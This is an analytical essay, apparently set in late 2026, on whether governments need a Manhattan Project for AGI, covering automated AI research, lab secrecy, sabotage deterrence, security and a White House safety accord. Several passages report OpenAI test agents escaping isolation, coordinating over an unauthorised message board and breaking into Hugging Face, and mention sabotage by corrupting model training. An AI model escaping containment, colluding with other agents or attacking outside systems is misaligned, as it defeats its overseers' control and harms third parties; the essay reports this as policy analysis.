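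Wrong answers are easier to reject in mathematics than in AI research. OpenAI's model made headway on about 9% of its problems, and a proof checker can reject much of the rest using almost no compute, but testing a new training method requires training a model with it. If agents proposed 4,000 methods and a laboratory tried each at Patel and Han's scale, the tests would take about 28,000 chip-hours, a trivial amount. If 400 of the methods looked promising and the laboratory tested each again with 10,000 times the compute, the second round would occupy 100,000 chips for about twelve days. A large company could afford that several times a year. The search is more expensive than in mathematics but well within reach of a programme the size of the Manhattan Project, so AI could provide a new way to buy ideas.

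This works only if someone has posed the right question. A lower loss and a higher score on a test of continual learning are clear targets, but there is no agreed test for the gaps that McCarthy thought the field had not yet identified. On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies were harming mathematics by pursuing famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but held that the real aim is understanding, for which solving problems is only a proxy.

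The distinction matters less in AI research, where a method that nobody understands can still train a better model. Developers used neural networks profitably for years without a good theory of why they worked. The distinction matters more when choosing what to look for. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided Google DeepMind's agents when they proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, noting METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That was in November, and a similar limit disappeared quickly in mathematics, as the proofs show.

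### How companies and governments are behaving

Levin and Maas thought that when people with inside knowledge behave unusually, outsiders should ask "What do they know that we don't?" In 2020 their evidence was modest budgets, cautious public statements and the absence of rumours about a secret state project. By late 2026 there was a good deal more evidence, and much of it was companies holding things back.

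The leading laboratories have stronger models than they sell. METR counted three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted their strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use.

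Companies might withhold a model because it is dangerous, too expensive to sell, or more valuable as a research tool. Only the last reason would be direct evidence of a runway, since the laboratory would have gained more by speeding up its own work than by serving customers. The reported doubts about safety are evidence of high capability, which is weaker evidence of a runway.

Anthropic's censorship of METR's report is a more specific clue. McCandlish defended it partly on commercial grounds, and partly because publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If Anthropic believes a rival could get the same acceleration from a description of its methods, it believes that at least part of the path is open to anyone with the money. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to want investors to think its methods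 were valuable. Against this, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the company's August risk report understated how fast it was accelerating.

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Businesses seldom ask to slow work on their main product when they think progress is about to stall. The appeal is therefore better evidence of continuing progress than a confident forecast, though it would be stronger if the companies had slowed down.

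Levin and Maas also told observers to watch for governments whose AI policy suddenly turned nationalistic. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

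The draft would let Beijing keep its best AI methods at home, as a government would want to do if it thought a sprint could reach AGI. But Beijing might also want bargaining power against American chip controls, or fear misuse, which the commerce ministry gave as one of its aims. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. China's best models were still appearing with open weights in November, which a government hiding a sprint would be unlikely to allow. The draft is evidence that China now considers some AI methods worth protecting. If it thought the remaining work was a matter of money, the likelier signs would be leading researchers disappearing from public conferences, open releases stopping and large budgets going to a programme nobody could describe.

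## Whether a government project is needed

Private companies are already turning money into better AI, so a government that wanted AGI sooner might only have to let them continue. Supporters of a government project argue that companies cannot do the whole job, and that a state could move faster, guard the technology from foreign spies, make it safe and control it legitimately. These are separate claims, and a government could do some of these things without running a project.

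### What the congressional commission proposed

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for, contains 32 recommendations. The first is for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half of that definition is close to superintelligence, so a programme could build AI that matches human ability and still fall short of the goal.

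The commission suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the defence secretary give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The commission was therefore asking the government to pay private firms and speed up their work, not to build a new Los Alamos.

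The commission gave little evidence of a race. In its executive summary, it found that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips. It described China as advancing rapidly, with "mixed success", through many government-led and ostensibly private efforts to build advanced models, but it did not identify a Chinese programme aimed at AGI in these findings. The commissioners also argued that a country leading in technologies with a first-mover advantage would tip the balance of power, but they did not show that AGI is such a technology.

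### Aschenbrenner's forecast and what has happened since

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought a government project was coming whether or not anyone recommended it. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared Washington's attitude to AI with its attitude to Covid in February 2020. New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected officials to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, and he expected one to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028.

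He did not insist on nationalisation. He suggested the laboratories might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own | Largely happened: in July, OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models |
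| Officials treat the strongest models as a matter of national security | Partly happened: developers may submit models for government testing before release |
| The leading laboratories merge into one national effort | Has not happened |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of it |
| Congress pays trillions of dollars for chips and power | Has not happened: private companies are paying |

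Aschenbrenner was right that AI would alarm the government. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, although Trump had promised at the start of his term to free AI from government constraints. Officials changed their minds because of models that could find security flaws very quickly, one of which, Mythos, Anthropic had withheld from the public.

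The response has been much milder than he predicted. In early August officials met the leading developers at the White House to settle the terms of the voluntary 30-day testing scheme. Goryachev's blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) describes a classified threshold and requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. In return, the companies get protection for their intellectual property. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. In September NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) still described the scheme's terms as unclear.

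The forecast could still come true, since it runs until the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner also expected officials to be slow. He recalled that after Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, the government formed a committee, and that Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. But enthusiastic language is a poor sign that a project is coming. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), but 21 months later the government has not pooled the companies' computers or staff.

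### Whether speed requires a state

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American compute could bring a very large training run forward by nearly two years, which is the strongest evidence that a state could go faster. Whether the country needs that speedup depends on how valuable a lead would be.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, because AI systems that do AI research would compress a decade of progress into a year. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, has published an argument that a temporary lead brings little reward. On this view, the competition between the United States and China has no end point, because new weapons have historically spread fast to other countries able to build them, and software is easier to copy than hardware. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise calls the contest a marathon, which a country wins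 by spreading AI through its economy.

The need for a government project depends largely on how quickly better AI turns into military power. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, points out in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that people still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods, and he expects AI to become superhuman in some fields well before others. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed fits Mazarr's view better than Aschenbrenner's for now. At that rate, a company would need five years to do a decade's work. If research speeds up much further, a lead of a few months would matter more, and so would the government's ability to pool chips.

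The companies, meanwhile, have asked for slower development, so the case for a faster programme rests mainly on fear that a rival will succeed first.

### Races against rivals who were not running

Germany had largely abandoned the race for an atomic bomb by the time Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. That June, Werner Heisenberg and other physicists told Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, that a bomb would take years. Germany needed its materials and workers for weapons it could use sooner, so Speer decided against a large programme. German physicists continued small-scale work on a reactor.

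In November 1944, while the Allies could still change course, an intelligence team following their armies into Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, heard around then that the Germans had given up, and he became the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. By then the project's factories were running, and the United States went on to use the bomb against Japan, which had no serious bomb programme.

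The missile gap of the late 1950s followed a similar course. In November 1957, a month after Sputnik, a committee of outside experts warned Eisenhower in the secret Gaither Report that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The highest estimates of Soviet missiles came from the Air Force, which would operate the American ones. The Army and Navy were more sceptical, but secrecy kept their dissent from most of the public. The United States learned in 1961 that there was no gap, but it kept building missiles. A few years before the missile gap, the Air Force had expected the Soviet Union to build hundreds of one type of long-range bomber, but the Soviets eventually built fewer than a hundred.

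The Soviet Union made the same mistake with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

These cases show that governments can misjudge a rival, but the Manhattan Project's founders had good reason to fear a German bomb. Hahn and Strassmann had discovered fission in Berlin. Germany had Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it seized, as Einstein told Roosevelt in 1939. In 1940 it also captured the Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use in place of graphite. Speer's decision was secret. Given how dangerous a German bomb would have been, even a modest chance of one justified starting the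 project.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. Many American officials did not expect the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb until the 1950s, but it tested one in August 1949. So a government should not assume that its fears of a rival are exaggerated.

Continuing a project unchanged after the evidence has changed is harder to defend. Large projects are hard to stop because workers, suppliers and officials come to depend on them. A government planning an AI project could decide beforehand what evidence about China would make it stop, and who outside the project would judge that evidence.

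For now, the evidence that China is sprinting is weak. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Chinese officials may be hiding their intentions, as Khrushchev hid how few missiles he had. But they could also see how much the American AI industry is spending and conclude that the United States is sprinting, which is how the Soviet mistake of the 1970s began.

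Some of the people who describe the threat also profit from it. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, observes that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory, and that AI companies benefit from safety rules that make it harder for smaller firms to compete. Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at about zero, which is hard to defend after the results of 2026. His point about incentives still holds, and the Air Force had a similar incentive during the missile gap.

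### Why a national project might invite sabotage

A project could also create the danger it was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) criticises the commission's plan on these grounds, arguing that it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

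Their reasoning resembles Katzke and Futerman's. China would face a disaster whether the Americans kept control of a superintelligence or lost it, so its leaders would try to stop the project before it finished. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

- A state begins by spying on the project.
- Its agents or hackers quietly corrupt the training, so that the finished model disappoints its makers.
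- It attacks power plants or cooling systems through their computers, even though the victim will notice.
- It bombs data centres.
- It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a government has little reason to seek a monopoly on AI if it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. It recommends pairing this deterrent with controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and with investment in ordinary military and economic uses of AI.

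A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how hard it would be to deter a determined government. Suppose sole possession of superintelligence is worth W to it, sabotage succeeds with probability s, and successful sabotage costs it L. The project is worth starting if

(1 − s)W > sL

so sabotage deters only when s is greater than W/(W + L). If the government thinks winning is worth ten times what it would lose in wrecked data centres, sabotage must have a 91% chance of success. A nuclear war would destroy far more than any victory was worth, so even a small chance of one deters. To get the same effect here, a rival would have to raise L by threatening things the government values more than computers, which is the most dangerous step on the ladder.

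Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND criticised the idea almost at once in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, saying it rested on optimistic assumptions. According to Semafor's summary, they argued that cloud computing makes it unlikely that an attacker would find a few central sites to knock out, and that governments struggled to track rivals' progress even on nuclear weapons.

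Mazarr later set out the objections at greater length, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. There is also no agreed point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, so each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it. Mazarr also rejects the comparison with the Cold War, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could disarm the other with a first strike, while this scheme depends on both sides being able to do so.

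AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to watch a rival's progress. Kaplan's disclosure about compute strengthens that objection. An intelligence agency counting chips in satellite photographs could easily have missed the improvement in Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which needed less training compute than Grok 3.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the charge of recklessness by arguing that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopted it as a doctrine, so it is more useful to ask how to make the situation more stable. This is a reasonable reply, but it does not solve the problem of knowing when to act, and a threat is dangerous when neither side can time it properly, even if it is inevitable.

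Private AI development is hard to sabotage because the work is spread over many companies and data centres. A national project that gathered its chips on one site, like the 7.4-gigawatt site in Berg and Ho's estimate, would be visible from space and much easier to attack, which would weaken RAND's best objection. It would also give a rival a clearer reason to strike, because it would look far more like a bid for monopoly than several companies selling the same services to anyone who pays.

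RAND's alternatives rely on making attacks on AI programmes pointless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, regard an all-out race to AGI as a serious security risk in itself and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each disperses and defends its own. Neither proposal requires the government to build AGI, but both would need government help to protect private data centres.

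### Protecting secrets and weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without repeating the training, and a spy who learns a laboratory's methods can help a rival train its own. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of such theft alone justifies a government project, because he believes a start-up cannot withstand the full effort of a major intelligence service. He wants extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical protection for data centres. He also predicted that Washington would act once it discovered that Chinese spies had penetrated the laboratories.

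The Hugging Face break-in supports his low opinion of the companies' security. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. These were the company's own agents, not foreign spies, so the incident is only indirect evidence about theft. But a company that cannot contain its own test systems probably has other weaknesses that a skilled intruder could use.

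Government control would not guarantee better results. The Manhattan Project vetted its staff, censored their mail and put armed guards around Los Alamos, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there on implosion, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union closely based its first bomb on that design.

Governments have also long protected secrets inside private firms. Defence companies employ people with security clearances, accept inspections and lose their contracts if they fail. Aschenbrenner himself cites Boeing, which made the B-29 bomber in a wartime programme that cost more than the Manhattan Project, then used military technology in its 707 airliner.

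Critics of a takeover extend this argument. Most military technology combines openly available inputs, such as steel, electricity and ordinary computers, with a few secret final steps. The government guards those steps and buys the rest. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Private companies may make parts for them but may never possess an assembled one. If AI is a general input like electricity, the armed forces can buy it from competing firms and keep their own data and applications secret.

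Events have weakened the electricity comparison. Anthropic withheld Mythos because the model was dangerous even without secret military additions, and ordinary OpenAI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A stolen copy of a model that can hack or do AI research would be immediately valuable.

Security is the strongest of the four arguments for government involvement, because only the state has counter-intelligence services and can defend a data centre against an armed attack. It doesn't justify government ownership, though, since the state could instead make strict security a condition of federal contracts or of releasing a powerful model. The August scheme already has such requirements for companies that take part, but participation is voluntary, so the scheme mostly affects firms that are already willing to meet them.

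### Whether a state would make it safer

Aschenbrenner thinks competition will push private laboratories to neglect safety. A laboratory with a six-month lead could stop for three months to investigate a warning sign and still be ahead, but one with a lead of a few weeks could not. A merged American project would have no domestic competitors, so it could use some of its lead over China to be careful. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week. He also wants the project to include Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies, and to offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. He admits he is "not confident that a government project would be competent" at handling the danger, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

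The forum essay *Manhattan project for aligned AI* proposes a project that would begin much later and be devoted entirely to safety. It describes a scenario in which leading AI scientists take the risk of catastrophe seriously only when some laboratory is months or a few years from building AGI. Dozens of them then join a programme with a budget of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars to build AGI that is "aligned", meaning it reliably pursues the goals people intend.

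The essay argued that such a project would fail if it began with present knowledge. Many of the best scientists would not join because they disagreed about what the problem was. Those who did join would have no road map, and conceptual work is hard to divide among more people, so even 40 well-funded leading scientists probably could not finish in a few years. In Levin and Maas's terms, the problem's surface area was too small. The essay concluded that researchers should prepare by making the danger easier to demonstrate and by narrowing down the possible approaches.

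A reader of the essay compared alignment research with the work on the atomic bomb in 1942. Once physicists knew the critical mass of uranium-235 and the rate at which a plant could separate it, they could estimate the time to a bomb by dividing the mass by the rate. Alignment researchers have no equivalent figures, so although more agents could test more ideas, nobody can yet calculate how much work it would take to make a superintelligent system safe.

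Other researchers think a national race would cause the catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman's argument that a project could threaten its makers applies whether the military or a start-up runs it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

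Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. According to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

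Amodei's plan had three parts. Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its systems, much like an employee's, and committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. The companies would agree on common safety standards, and governments would cooperate. Sam Altman promised the same access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

A company can do only the first part alone. METR's investigation of Anthropic is an early example. The other two parts need rivals to trust one another, and a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to those that do not. A government can solve that problem by applying one rule to everybody. It can do so without building AGI, and a project created to win a race would have strong reasons not to slow down.

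### The accord

Trump at first blamed "very negative forces" for the alarm, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He had earlier called warnings of doom a hoax. On 29 September, however, he and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company that trains advanced models is to have:

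- internal controls on what its models can do, including checks that they do not hack other systems
- a team that tests whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet to set common standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. This resembles the second part of Amodei's plan, but they did not agree to slow down.

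Trump said of the arrangement, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, as Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. She also sees a real change in the attitude of the administration, whose officials had distrusted outside evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters want to slow AI down.

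Critics found the accord too weak. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* notes that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. The best argument for the accord is that it settles what each company should report and to whom, which would make a later law easier to write. However, a company that ignored the accord would face embarrassment but no penalty.

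The government's stated priority is still to be first. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, he said its purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", Hindustan Times reported. So the government has endorsed the companies' safety checks but not their wish for a slower pace. A project run by the same government now would probably have the same priority, but the safety case for a project depends on it not having that priority.

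### Who should control it

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be a weapon as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that no chief executive should command one. This argument about legitimacy does not depend on whether a state would be faster or more careful. He thinks a chief executive could even use superintelligence to overthrow the government, without help from employees, whom AI would already have replaced. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American armed forces for more than two centuries. He notes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He was probably thinking of OpenAI's non-profit board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

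The accord does little to address his concern. Its auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which the public does not elect. Eastland cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Voters can act on that preference through Congress, but they can't vote on how Anthropic or OpenAI is run.

Government ownership would also concentrate power, as Katzke and Futerman warn, and the Manhattan Project is a poor model of democratic control. Roosevelt kept it from most of Congress and from his vice-president, Harry Truman, who received a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945. In July, Szilard organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before making surrender terms public and giving Japan a chance to accept them. Groves delayed the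 petition, and it probably never reached Truman. Aschenbrenner recognises the problem and suggests that the Senate should confirm the heads of an AI project.

Congress could control a dangerous technology while leaving the laboratories in private hands. It could license the most powerful models, require the accord's audits by law, or give a regulator the power to stop a training run. These measures would answer much of the objection to unaccountable chief executives. They would work less well if superintelligence arrived within months, the situation for which Aschenbrenner wants a project, because a regulator would have little time to act. But a project started in that hurry would be even less likely to have proper oversight. Congress did not place atomic energy under a civilian commission until August 1946, a year after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
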